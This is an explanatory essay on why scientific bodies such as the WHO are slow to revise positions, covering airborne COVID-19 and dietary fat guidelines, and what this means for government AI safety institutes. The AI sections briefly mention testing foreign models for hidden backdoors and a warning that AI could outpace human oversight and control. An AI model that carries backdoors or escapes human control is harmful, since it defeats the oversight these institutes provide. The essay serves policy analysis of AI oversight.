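# How authoritative scientific bodies fail to update, and the risk this poses for AI safety institutes

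## What it means for a scientific body to fail to update, and what AI safety institutes do

An authoritative scientific body is an institution whose statements other people treat as the settled scientific position. The World Health Organization (WHO) is the most familiar example, and national committees that write dietary or prescribing guidelines play the same role in narrower fields. Doctors, ministries, journalists and courts rely on such bodies because hardly anyone has time to read the underlying studies. This is mostly sensible, but it means that a body's mistakes reach many people who have no way of spotting them.

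Scientific bodies sometimes hold to a mistake long after good evidence against it appears, as the WHO did when it denied that COVID-19 spread through the air. The same could happen to the public bodies that governments have set up since 2023 to test advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour. These are usually called AI safety institutes, although the British and American ones have dropped "safety" from their names.

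### Three jobs with different standards of proof

Authoritative bodies warn early of possible dangers, certify what scientists agree on, and tell people what to do. These jobs require different amounts of evidence.

Certifying a consensus requires strong evidence, because the certificate is useful only if people can then stop checking. A warning requires much less, since a groundless warning usually does less harm than a missing one, though people soon stop listening to a body that warns about everything. The evidence needed for practical advice depends on the stakes. Suppose a precaution has a downside of size C and would fully prevent a harm of size H, and the harm is real with probability p. The precaution is worth taking whenever p × H is greater than C, which means whenever p is greater than C/H.

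Suppose the evidence puts the chance that a common food additive damages the liver at 40%, and the damage, if real, would cost 20 times as much as replacing the additive. Replacement then makes sense at any probability above 5%, so the body should warn the public and advise manufacturers to switch. It should also refuse to certify that the additive damages the liver, which is consistent with the warning because certification requires a probability far above 40%.

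Problems arise when officials apply the standard of proof for one job to another. "Nobody has established that this is harmful" is a fair report of the consensus, but it easily becomes "carry on" when given as advice and "this is safe" in a headline. The opposite error occurs when advice that was reasonable at 40% confidence is repeated for a decade until people take it for established fact.

### What counts as failing to update

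A scientific body fails to update when it keeps a position that the evidence available at the time should have changed, or when it changes a position without saying so.

The words "available at the time" rule out judging a body by hindsight. Suppose a drug committee puts the chance that a medicine harms the heart at 10%, the studies published by then support roughly that figure, and the medicine later turns out to harm the heart. The committee's estimate was sound, though its advice may have been poor if precautions were easy to take. Conversely, a body that ignores strong contrary evidence has failed even if later research supports its view, because it had no good reason for its confidence at the time.

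The ideal test of whether a scientific body has failed to update is to give the evidence, exactly as it stood on a given date, to competent people with no stake in the answer and ask whether they would keep the body's position. Those people usually know how the question was later settled, so historians have to rely on rougher signs: whether other competent bodies with the same evidence changed position earlier, whether critics had put the decisive argument in writing before events proved them right, and whether the body's own rules of evidence, applied evenly to both sides, would have required a change. Even these signs can mislead. A rival body may have moved early because the new view was fashionable, and for each vindicated critic there are others, now forgotten, whose objections were not borne out.

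This test allows for reasonable caution. A cautious body says that it does not yet know, names the finding that would change its position, and recommends precautions that are easy to take in the meantime. It does not present its uncertainty as a negative result. If it says "this does not spread by touch" when it cannot yet tell, it will have to retract the statement if touch turns out to spread the disease. If nobody at a body that is holding out against new evidence can say what would change its position, the body is probably not being cautious.

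The definition counts silent changes as failures to update, even when the new position is correct. When a body rewrites a web page without announcing the change, people who followed the old advice are not told to stop, and institutions that copied the old text keep using it. Outsiders also cannot tell how often the body errs, so they cannot judge how far to trust it.

Update lag is the time between the evidence that should change a body's position and the body's public change of position. The end date is usually easy to find, unless the body changed its position without announcing it. The start date is easier to dispute, because evidence tends to accumulate over several papers. If a credible contrary study came out in 2010, a second team confirmed it in 2013, and the guideline changed in 2018, the lag is best reported as five to eight years. Some lag is unavoidable, since a careful review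 takes time and a body that changed its position after every new paper would be useless.

The faster a subject changes, the less delay a scientific body can tolerate. A two-year delay might do little harm in nutrition, but in AI it could cover several generations of systems. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run, with the leading companies' closed models. It found that recent open models matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. A judgement that some ability is safely out of the public's reach can therefore become wrong within half a year.

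### How medicine ranks its evidence

People disagree about what evidence should change a position. Medicine's standard tool for settling such disputes is an evidence hierarchy, which ranks study types by reliability.

In an observational study, researchers record what people do and what happens to them, without intervening. If people who take a certain vitamin have fewer heart attacks, the vitamin may be preventing them, or people who take vitamins may also exercise more and be able to afford better food. Researchers can adjust only for the differences they measured.

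In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random who gets the vitamin. With enough participants, the two groups will be very similar in everything else, including things nobody thought to measure, so a large difference in heart attacks is almost certainly due to the vitamin. This is why most hierarchies of evidence put randomised trials near the top, observational studies lower down, and expert opinion at the bottom.

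The ranking is a good default, but it needs exceptions. Nobody has randomly assigned teenagers to take up smoking, so a health ministry that insisted on such a trial would still not have acted against smoking. A body can also use the ranking as an excuse not to update, if its experts demand trials from their critics when no trial supports their own position.

### The institutes as they stand in late 2026

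Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes these three as a distinct type: technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Their work centred on safety evaluations, which test what a system can do and how it behaves in areas such as cyberattacks or chemical and biological misuse. That description still mostly fits, though the institutes' names and the politics around them have changed.

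**The UK AI Security Institute** (AISI) is a research organisation inside a government department, with more than 100 technical staff. It looks for risks to national security and public safety, works on safeguards, and exists chiefly to inform governments. Much of its influence comes from testing models before their release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way, and note that several other national institutes use its testing software, Inspect. They add that it cannot compel a company to hand over a model, and in the autumn of 2026 it lost its early access for 17 days. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said that because AISI relies on goodwill, it has no guarantee that it will see a new model before release, that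 it will hear about incidents, or that anyone will act when its safety assessment differs from the company's.

AISI now does all three jobs of an authoritative body. On 29 November 2026 it sent a warning letter to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, who read parts of it to a parliamentary committee the next day. According to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), AISI wrote that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though it was "highly uncertain" about this. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that AISI also told the government that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. This is early warning done properly, because AISI stated its uncertainty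 openly. The same week, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, announced that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, and offered companies AISI's help with independent evaluation. Standards look much more like certified consensus, and evaluating a company's model is close to advice. Because all of these come from AISI, readers could easily give them the same weight.

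**The American centre** has had three names. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to ARI's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest change probably follows from an executive order of 29 September 2026, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", which is cited in an updated notice on Friesen's *What is Super Intelligence?* (2024). CAISSI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency within the Commerce Department. It is tiny and had no permanent leader in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

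NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the center's official remit. CAISSI is industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial systems. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and runs unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also examines foreign systems, including for hidden backdoors, and has assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISSI is also supposed to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, so the body that measures the risks of American AI must also argue against some of the rules that other countries might base on those measurements.

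Like AISI, CAISSI depends on developers' consent, and it does not handle the most sensitive American testing. An executive order of June 2026 gave classified assessment of models' hacking abilities to the national security agencies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The government then asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before their first release to selected partners. This scheme is also voluntary. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), the White House finalised it in August without publishing it.

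**The EU AI Office** is the exception, because it is a regulator. It sits within the European Commission and evaluates models partly to enforce the EU's AI Act. *AI Safety Institutes*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, singled it out early on for its power to demand information from developers and impose sanctions. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to use all the Act's powers over general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model itself, restrict it or order it off the market, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A mistaken assessment by the Office can therefore become a binding decision, whereas a mistaken British assessment misinforms a minister, who may or may not act on it.

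These bodies meet in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which governments founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. Members share methods through the network, which has no authority over developers. The field is young. The network completed its first guidance on best practice in July 2026, and AI testing has nothing yet as settled as medicine's evidence hierarchy.

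### Risk models

Before an institute can test anything, its staff have to decide what to look for. A risk model is an institute's account of which harms AI could cause, how it could cause them, and which test results would signal them.

With biological weapons, for example, the harm is a deliberate outbreak. One possible route is that a person with bad intentions and no laboratory training asks an AI system for the practical know-how that textbooks leave out. The signal would be "uplift", meaning that people do better with the system than without it. Testers could recruit novices, randomly give some of them the AI and the others only a web search, and count how many in each group complete a set of harmless laboratory tasks that require similar skills. Medicine values randomised trials like this, but they are slow and expensive, so a tester in a hurry may give the model a written virology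 exam instead. The institutes have not yet settled how to measure uplift. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is a draft, open for comment until 22 February 2027.

If the risk model is wrong, and novices are held back mainly by poor lab technique and a lack of equipment, an AI model could outscore professional virologists on the exam and add very little danger. The institute would then raise a false alarm. The resulting restrictions might hamper useful medical research, and people would take the institute's next warning less seriously.

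Or suppose that the dangerous user is a competent biologist who needs help with only one difficult step, or that the AI can order materials and services on its own. The novice trial could then find no uplift, and the institute would truthfully report that result. Readers would take it as reassurance about biological weapons in general, although the trial had covered only one route. Repeating the trial with more novices would make people more confident in that wrong conclusion.

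The same caution applies to whole categories of harm. In its letter, AISI wrote about people losing control of AI systems, a danger it called highly uncertain. CAISI's remit includes no examples of that kind, and its stated focus is on demonstrable risks. A model could pass every CAISI test for hacking, biology and chemistry, and a reader of the results would still learn almost nothing about the risk of people losing control of it.

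## Inherited definitions and unequal standards of proof: airborne transmission

On 28 March 2020, the WHO announced that COVID-19 was not airborne, repeating what most infection-control specialists had believed for about a century. The belief had begun as a sensible correction of an older mistake. Specialists kept it despite the evidence against it, partly because the guidelines contained a wrong number and partly because they demanded much stronger proof of airborne spread than of any other kind.

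A respiratory infection can spread by touch, by droplets or by aerosols. Droplets are particles that an infected person sprays, which either land in somebody's eyes, nose or mouth or fall to the ground nearby. Aerosols are smaller particles that float, so other people can breathe them in. A disease that spreads this way is airborne. The route determines which precautions are needed. Washing hands helps against touch and keeping a distance helps against droplets, but aerosols require fresh or filtered air and respirators, which are masks that seal against the face (such as the N95 in the United States and the FFP3 in Britain).

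### How droplets became the default

The main history of this belief is *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* (Jimenez, Marr and colleagues, 2022). Many of its 23 authors had taken part in the dispute. One of them, Lidia Morawska, had co-written the best-known open letter to health agencies on the subject, and Medical Xpress (2022) quoted the lead author, Jose-Luis Jimenez, as saying that "maybe we have to badger the establishment a little". The team looked for studies that contradicted the prevailing theories, but started from sources they already knew. Outsiders can check their dates, quotations and physics, but their account of why officials resisted is closer to an argument for one side.

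For about two thousand years, Western doctors blamed epidemics on miasma, or foul air. Nineteenth-century researchers then showed that cholera spreads through water, childbed fever on unwashed hands and malaria through mosquitoes, but many people went on blaming the air for other diseases. In 1910 Charles Chapin, the health officer of Providence, Rhode Island, published *The Sources and Modes of Infection*, in which he argued that most common infections pass between people who touch or stand close together. He also wrote that he could not teach people to avoid contact as long as they believed that the air itself was dangerous.

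Chapin had no good evidence against airborne spread, and he realised that floating germs might also explain why people infect those near them. He concluded that doctors could discard airborne spread "as a working hypothesis", but left the question open for tuberculosis. His advice was defensible in 1910. But Chapin later led the American Public Health Association, his book remained a standard text for decades, and his successors taught his provisional rejection of airborne spread as fact.

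They also simplified earlier research to fit it. In the 1890s Carl Flügge's team in Germany had people talk, cough and sneeze near plates of agar, a jelly on which bacteria grow. The team waited up to five hours for particles to settle, so its "droplets" included particles that had floated in the air. According to *How did we get here* (2021), by Randall, Ewing and colleagues including Marr and Jimenez, public health officials later reduced this work to the claim that only large wet drops matter and that these land within a metre or two.

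Chapin's followers relied mainly on the fact that people catch respiratory infections most easily from someone close by, which they took as proof that droplets spread the infections. But aerosols are also most concentrated near the person breathing them out, just as cigarette smoke is thickest near the smoker. Suppose the chance of seeing more infection at close range is 95% if a disease spreads by droplets and 90% if it spreads by aerosols. Seeing it should then multiply the odds of droplets over aerosols by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06.

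Alexander Langmuir, who ran epidemiology at the CDC, the American public health agency, for two decades from 1949, made this mistake in a study of military barracks. He and his colleagues reduced crowding, expecting disease to fall if droplets were responsible and to stay the same if aerosols were. Disease fell, and they counted this as evidence for droplets, although it would also have fallen if aerosols were responsible.

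### The price of an exception

In the 1930s the Harvard engineer William Wells and his wife Mildred, a physician, worked out what happens to a droplet after it leaves the mouth. It dries as it falls. A large droplet reaches the ground still wet, but a small one dries out first and leaves a speck that can float for hours. William Wells put the boundary between large and small at about 100 microns (0.1 millimetres), roughly the thickness of a human hair.

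The Wellses also installed ultraviolet lamps high in classrooms to kill germs that rose with the warm air, and cases of measles and chickenpox dropped sharply. Later trials gave mixed results. Jimenez and colleagues attribute this to children in those trials also sharing buses and other indoor spaces without lamps. At the time, however, many experts concluded that airborne spread was unimportant, and some critics accused the couple of reviving the miasma theory.

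Tuberculosis became the first exception only after an elaborate experiment. For two years Wells, Richard Riley and Cretyl Mills piped the air from a tuberculosis ward to 150 guinea pigs, and about three animals a month caught the disease. None did in a comparison group that breathed the same air after ultraviolet treatment. Mills, who did most of the daily work, also caught tuberculosis. The results came out in 1962, and specialists finally accepted that tuberculosis is airborne. Flügge's school had infected animals with the coughs of tuberculosis patients by 1899, though at closer range and with less control over the airflow.

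Experts made exceptions for other diseases only case by case. They accepted that measles and chickenpox were airborne only in the 1980s, after several outbreaks in which people caught them without ever having been in the same room as the person who was ill. When smallpox spread through a German hospital in 1970, investigators concluded that it had travelled through the air only after ruling out every other route, and they admitted having been "initially prejudiced" against the idea. Specialists then treated the outbreak as a unique event and continued to describe smallpox as a droplet disease.

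Droplet transmission was never held to such a standard of proof. Jimenez and colleagues cite a literature review, from the start of the pandemic, that found no direct evidence that large droplets were the route of transmission for any disease.

### The 5-micron line

By 2020 the WHO and the CDC drew the line between droplets and aerosols at 5 microns, one-twentieth of Wells's figure. Randall and colleagues traced the citations in the two agencies' guidelines. Many documents gave no source for the number, and others led back to Wells, whose 1934 papers do not mention it.

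The 5-micron cutoff seems to come from research on lungs. Studies of dusty workplaces in the 1930s and 1940s suggested that only particles of about 1 to 5 microns reach the deepest part of the lung, where tuberculosis takes hold. Tuberculosis was also the only important disease that specialists of the 1960s accepted as airborne. At some point people began treating the size that reaches the deep lung as the size that stays in the air, and by 1964 Langmuir was using 5 microns to separate droplets from aerosols. Randall and colleagues found no document in which anyone explicitly makes this mistake, so it is an inference, though a convincing one.

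In still air, a 5-micron particle takes about half an hour to fall 1.5 metres. The falling speed of small particles grows roughly with the square of their width, so a 100-micron particle, which is 20 times wider, falls about 400 times faster and lands in around five seconds. Only the larger particle behaves as the guidelines said droplets do. The error is greater in real rooms, because indoor air usually moves at several centimetres a second, while a 5-micron particle sinks at less than a millimetre a second. Breath is also a warm, turbulent cloud that carries particles of many sizes.

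The guidelines therefore put particles between 5 and roughly 100 microns in the wrong category. Doctors who trusted the guidelines would expect those particles to drop to the floor within a metre or two, but people can inhale them. The correct boundary was available all along, even on a web page from the CDC's own occupational medicine branch. *SARS-CoV-2 indoor air transmission is a threat that can be addressed*, a paper from a scientific workshop held during the pandemic, recommends moving the official boundary to 100 microns.

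The distance rule had separate origins and rested on equally poor physics. During the Crimean War, official advice for British barracks was to keep beds three feet apart. In the 1940s, photographs of sneezes seemed to confirm that droplets travel only a short way, but the pictures covered an area just one or two metres wide. The microbiologist M. H. Gordon had already shown that germs can travel much farther. After an influenza outbreak among British MPs, he gargled a broth of harmless red bacteria, recited Shakespeare to an empty House of Commons, and later found colonies growing on plates more than 21 metres away.

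Keeping a distance reduces infection because exhaled air thins out as it spreads, and this partial success helped hide the error. The wrong explanation caused serious problems once officials used it to choose other precautions. Schools spent billions of dollars on plastic screens to block droplets. The screens did little against aerosols, and Jimenez and colleagues cite evidence that they increased transmission.

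### Twenty-one months of revisions

The WHO's post of 28 March 2020 began "FACT: COVID-19 is NOT airborne" and described claims to the contrary as misinformation. It made an exception for certain medical procedures, such as putting a tube down a patient's throat. Lewis (2022), in *Why the WHO took two years to say COVID is airborne*, reports that on 23 December 2021 the WHO finally, and quietly, edited a web page to say that people can catch the virus by inhaling it at short range, and that "long-range airborne transmission" can occur in crowded or badly ventilated rooms.

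Between those dates the WHO and the CDC changed their positions in small steps, sometimes backwards. According to Nogrady (2024), the WHO first publicly acknowledged in October 2020 that airborne spread is important, while Jimenez and colleagues date that acknowledgement to April 2021.

| Date | Body | What it did | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | WHO | Declared that COVID-19 was not airborne | Jimenez and colleagues |
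| March 2020 | CDC | Said that the virus spreads mainly through respiratory droplets | Randall and colleagues |
| July 2020 | WHO | Conceded that airborne spread was possible but unlikely | Jimenez and colleagues |
| September 2020 | CDC | Accepted airborne spread on its website, then removed the text three days later | Jimenez and colleagues |
| October 2020 | WHO | Acknowledged that airborne spread is important | Nogrady |
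| October 2020 | CDC | Began to use the words "airborne" and "aerosol" | Randall and colleagues |
| November 2020 | WHO | Promoted ventilation without explaining why | Jimenez and colleagues |
| 30 April 2021 | WHO | Said that aerosols are important, without the word "airborne" | Jimenez and colleagues |
| 7 May 2021 | CDC | Acknowledged that inhaling aerosols is important | Jimenez and colleagues |
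| 23 December 2021 | WHO | Used the word "airborne" on its web page about transmission | Lewis |

The November 2020 advice on ventilation suggests that some officials had changed their minds before the WHO changed its formal position, since ventilation makes sense only against an airborne virus. Around April 2021 a senior WHO official told an interviewer that "the reason we're promoting ventilation is that this virus can be airborne", and added that the organisation avoided the word "airborne". Neither the WHO nor the CDC publicised its revisions with a press conference or a major campaign, so people who had been told in March 2020 that airborne spread was misinformation could easily have missed the correction.

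Measured from the scientists' open letter of July 2020, the update lag was about three months by Nogrady's date, ten months if the April 2021 statement is the real change, and more than 17 months if only the word "airborne" counts. The strongest evidence that this was a failure by the standards of the time comes from Soumya Swaminathan, then the WHO's chief scientist, who said in November 2022 that the WHO should have made its announcement much earlier, based on the evidence it already had.

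### What counted as evidence

Some of that evidence arrived very early. Chinese health officials were describing the virus as airborne by February 2020. When hospitals in Wuhan introduced full airborne precautions, staff infections fell sharply. In March, most of the singers at one choir rehearsal in Skagit County, Washington, fell ill. One sick singer could hardly have sprayed droplets into so many faces, but the singers had also shared snacks and stacked chairs, so people who doubted airborne transmission could still attribute the outbreak to touch.

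In July 2020 Morawska and the aerosol researcher Donald Milton published their open letter, with the support of 239 scientists, asking health agencies to take airborne spread seriously. Clearer cases followed. In quarantine hotels, people caught the virus from guests in other rooms whom they had never met, and hospital staff caught it despite wearing surgical masks and eye protection.

In April 2021 Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, and five colleagues set out ten reasons in *The Lancet* for thinking that the virus is mainly airborne. Eight were observations:

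- Single events often infected many people at once.
- The virus passed between people in neighbouring hotel rooms.
- People who were not coughing or sneezing caused a large share of infections.
- The virus spread much more indoors than outdoors.
- It spread in hospitals that took precautions against droplets.
- Researchers had found live virus in the air.
- Others had found the virus in air filters and ducts.
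- Caged animals caught it from other animals through an air duct.

The remaining two reasons were that no study had produced strong evidence against airborne spread, and that there was little evidence that droplets or surfaces were the main route.

Most of these observations, taken alone, could be explained another way. Someone might have carried the virus down a hotel corridor on their hands, and a hospital worker might have caught it at home. A single explanation for all of them, other than airborne spread, is much harder to find. But a committee that examines each study alone, and sets it aside if another route is conceivable, will never weigh the evidence as a whole.

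In 2020 the WHO commissioned a systematic review of airborne transmission that had a similar flaw. According to Jimenez and colleagues, it considered only whether researchers had recovered live virus from the air. Nobody had recovered the live pathogen from the air for tuberculosis, measles or chickenpox, all of which the WHO accepted as airborne. A review that excludes most kinds of evidence will find little, even when there is plenty. The WHO published no equivalent review of the evidence for droplet transmission, which it called the main route.

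Some of its experts also expected an airborne virus to be more contagious than COVID-19 then appeared to be, but tuberculosis of the lungs spreads only through the air and is less contagious than COVID-19. Others accepted airborne spread only in crowded, stuffy rooms. Accepting even that should have settled the argument, because if the air carries enough virus to infect people across a room, the air within arm's length of an infected person must be even more dangerous.

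### The missing disciplines

According to Randall and colleagues, the WHO's infection prevention and control committee included several experts on handwashing but no specialists in airborne transmission, whether from aerosol science or fluid dynamics. One prominent member had written in 2015 that there was "general consensus" that SARS, caused by a close relative of the COVID-19 virus, was not airborne, even though the WHO described SARS as airborne.

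The committee's membership helps explain why the 5-micron error lasted. An aerosol physicist would probably have spotted it within minutes, but hospital infection specialists had seen the number in their textbooks and had little reason to recalculate it. Those in modern hospitals were also unlikely to see much airborne spread at work, because many of their wards had excellent ventilation.

It also weakens the claim that the WHO was following the consensus. That consensus was among infection-control specialists, and many of the engineers and aerosol scientists who studied how particles move through air disagreed with it.

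### Sandman's five reasons

In *Why Did It Take the World Health Organization So Long to Acknowledge* (2022), Peter Sandman, a risk communication specialist who has written about the WHO since the 2000s, gives five reasons for the delay. He does not claim expertise on aerosols or inside knowledge of these decisions.

1. The WHO sees its scientific role as certifying what experts already agree on, so its statements lag behind when knowledge changes quickly.
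2. Like many public health bodies, it has trouble admitting uncertainty, especially in a crisis, when everyone wants a firm answer.
3. It does not like to announce that it has changed its mind.
4. It was afraid of seeming alarmist again. Bird flu, SARS and MERS had never become pandemics. Swine flu did in 2009, but it was so mild that European politicians accused the WHO of hyping a "fake pandemic" to sell vaccines.
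5. Its policy goals affected which evidence it emphasised. Officials wanted people to take calm precautions, and a virus drifting around the room sounded like something nobody could avoid.

Sandman has the best evidence for the third reason. In 2005 the WHO hired Jody Lanard, who is married to Sandman, to draft guidelines on communicating during outbreaks. Lanard proposed six, and the member states adopted five. They rejected the one that told officials to acknowledge mistakes and apologise for them.

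The second and third reasons also reinforce each other. A body that writes "FACT" in capital letters has to contradict itself in public to change its view, which is harder than revising a claim that "most experts tentatively believe" something. Sandman describes minutes of expert advisory meetings at which members agree that they were wrong and then decide to say nothing, for fear of losing the public's trust. Sandman does not name the bodies, so his account shows only that this happens, not that it happened at the WHO.

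Jimenez and colleagues also cite money as a motive. If the virus was airborne, hospitals would need respirators and governments might have to pay for better ventilation in public buildings, while handwashing cost them almost nothing. This is plausible, but the authors infer it from the incentives. Their most direct evidence of face-saving is a private remark by an unnamed adviser to a national government.

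### How good was the WHO's defence?

The WHO had a reasonable case for caution in the spring of 2020. Sandman, who is otherwise critical, says there was real uncertainty about the relative importance of droplets and aerosols, and that experts were still arguing about it in August 2021. The early studies were weak. Researchers found the virus's genetic material on hospital air vents but did not show that the virus there could still infect anyone. Hospitals in Wuhan had adopted several precautions at once, so nobody could tell which had worked. May Chu, a clinical professor of epidemiology, told Nature that the WHO tends to be conservative because it does not want to issue information that later proves wrong. Sandman thinks the WHO is probably right not to promote outlying opinions.

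All of this would have justified the WHO in saying "we do not know yet", but not in flatly denying airborne transmission. The denial was also a claim about the virus, and it had less evidence behind it than the claim that the virus was airborne. By calling the opposing view misinformation, the WHO also made it harder for doctors and journalists to take its critics seriously.

The shortage of respirators is a better excuse for some of the advice, since telling every nurse to wear one would not have produced more. But a shortage is a reason to ration respirators openly, and it has no bearing on how a virus spreads. Opening windows and moving gatherings outdoors were easy precautions, worth recommending even if the chance of airborne spread had been only 10%. The WHO could have recommended both in March 2020 without first concluding that the virus was airborne.

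### New definitions and old guidance

In 2024, after two years of work, the WHO replaced its terminology. It now calls particles of every size "infectious respiratory particles", and uses "through the air" for diseases that spread when people inhale these particles or when the particles land on their eyes, nose or mouth. Dropping the size boundary removes the 5-micron error, although Nogrady reports that some researchers doubted whether the new terms would help in the next pandemic. The terms do not specify how much evidence a committee should require before it recommends respirators.

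British guidance kept the old advice after the WHO had stopped supporting it. The Royal College of Nursing's *Independent review of guidelines for the prevention and control*, from March 2021, found that the national guidance still relied on early WHO advice that newer evidence had overtaken. A Royal College of Nursing follow-up found that a draft from that September still did not acknowledge that airborne spread was likely outside certain medical procedures. The next change came in March 2022, when, according to *Letter RE airborne transmission inconsistencies and IPC guidance* (2022), officials changed one word in the section on when staff must wear respirators, from "wholly" to "predominately". The old wording covered only infections that spread entirely through the air, which excluded any that also spread by droplets, even if most transmission was airborne.

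The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, an independent public inquiry that was not a party to the scientific dispute, largely agreed with the critics. It commissioned its main account of the physics, *An expert report on the physical sciences underpinning Covid-19 transmission*, from a bioengineer, Beggs (2024). In *Impact of Covid-19 pandemic on healthcare systems* (2026), published on 19 March 2026, the Inquiry concluded that the initial guidance was flawed because officials had assumed that the virus spread by contact and had failed to consider properly how far it also spread through the air.

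The UK Covid-19 Inquiry wants any future group that writes such guidance to include experts in the science of viral transmission as well as clinicians, and to explain the reasoning behind its precautions. It also wants to reverse the burden of proof, so that guidance must allow for every plausible route of transmission until there is enough evidence to rule it out. The Inquiry recognised that this would take resources, and told governments to make sure they have enough people trained to fit respirators. The rule would also protect other assumptions. For example, hospitals would have to keep disinfecting surfaces until somebody showed that surfaces did not matter, although this was an expensive distraction in the last pandemic. Even so, unnecessary cleaning does much less harm than leaving nurses without respirators.

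The Department of Health and Social Care published the *UK government response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 3 report* (2026) on 14 September 2026. Three months earlier, the Greater Manchester Hazards Centre (2026), a campaign group, was still asking ministers to formally recognise COVID-19 as airborne and update all infection-control guidance to match. It also asked for mandatory reviews whenever new evidence emerges, and wanted these written into law because it no longer trusted recommendations.

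## Advice issued before strong evidence, then defended: dietary guidelines

The WHO's denial of airborne transmission was a factual claim that officials could have checked against evidence they already had. American officials, by contrast, gave the whole country advice on dietary fat before anyone knew whether following it would save lives, and they expected later research to prove them right. When large trials failed to do so, much of the advice stayed in place for decades.

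### The gamble on fat

The advice came from the diet-heart hypothesis. On this view, saturated fat, plentiful in butter, cheese and fatty meat, raises blood cholesterol, which then clogs the arteries and causes heart attacks. If so, people should replace saturated fat with products such as corn or soybean oil, which are rich in linoleic acid, a polyunsaturated fat.

In 1961 the American Heart Association, a medical charity, advised heart attack survivors to change the fat in their diet. According to *A network analysis of the propagation of evidence*, the case for this advice had three parts. People who ate more saturated fat tended to have more cholesterol in their blood, people with more cholesterol had more heart disease, and short experiments had shown that changing the fat in someone's diet changed their cholesterol. Each part had some support, but no randomised trial had yet tested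 whether heart patients who changed the fat in their diet had fewer heart attacks.

In 1977 a US Senate committee chaired by George McGovern turned the advice into national goals. It wanted Americans to cut fat from about 40% of their calories to 30%, saturated fat to 10%, and cholesterol in food to 300 milligrams a day, the amount in roughly one and a half eggs. When some scientists asked for more research first, McGovern replied that senators could not wait for every last shred of evidence. In 1980 the Department of Agriculture (USDA) and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued the first *Dietary Guidelines for Americans*, which told people to avoid too much fat, saturated fat and cholesterol. Later editions added numerical limits.

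Harcombe and colleagues (2015), who are critics of the guidelines, found six trials that had reported by then, with 2,467 participants, all of them men. Five of the six had recruited only men who already had heart disease. Across the trials, 370 men who changed their diets died, as did 370 who did not. The Food and Nutrition Board of the National Academy of Sciences also reviewed the evidence in 1980, but it saw no good reason for healthy people to restrict cholesterol. Its critics pointed out that some members had worked for the food industry.

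Whether the gamble was reasonable depends on how much harm the advice could do. Heart disease was the country's biggest killer, and swapping butter for margarine seemed harmless, so even a modest chance of benefit would have justified the swap as a precaution. But people who eat less of one food usually eat more of another, and officials did not know what Americans would eat instead. Many chose margarine and shortening made from partially hydrogenated oils, which contain trans fats. These turned out to be worse for the heart than saturated fat. HHS and USDA's *The Scientific Foundation for the Dietary Guidelines for Americans*, a January 2026 document that argues against much of the old advice, dates the peak in use of these products to 2001. In 2002 the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, concluded that people should eat as little industrial trans fat as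 possible.

### Three trials

The largest test of the diet-heart hypothesis was the Minnesota Coronary Experiment, which ran from 1968 to 1973 in a nursing home and six state mental hospitals. Ivan Frantz and Ancel Keys randomly assigned 9,570 patients to one of two diets that looked alike. One was high in saturated fat, and the other replaced about half of that fat with corn oil and corn-oil margarine. Neither the patients nor the staff who assessed them knew who was getting which diet.

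Frantz published the main results only in 1989, 16 years after the trial ended. Ramsden, Zamora and colleagues (2016), in *Re-evaluation of the traditional diet-heart hypothesis*, recovered more of the data from old magnetic tapes, paper files and a forgotten 1981 master's thesis. Among patients who stayed at least a year, cholesterol fell by 13.8% on the corn-oil diet and by 1.0% on the ordinary diet. The corn-oil group did not live longer, and its rate of heart attacks and sudden deaths was about the same as the other group's. *The Lipid–Heart Hypothesis and the Keys Equation Defined the Dietary Guidelines* gives Frantz's rates for these events as 27.2 per 1,000 person-years on corn oil and 25.7 on the ordinary diet.

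The most quoted result of the reanalysis is that the risk of death was 22% higher for every 30 mg/dL that a patient's cholesterol fell. The link was just as strong in the group that did not get the corn-oil diet, so serious illness, which lowers cholesterol, is a likelier explanation than harm from the corn oil. Ramsden and colleagues adjusted for weight loss and falling blood pressure, two signs of frailty, and the link remained, but these are crude measures of how ill someone is. The researchers acknowledge that this part of their analysis cannot show cause and effect.

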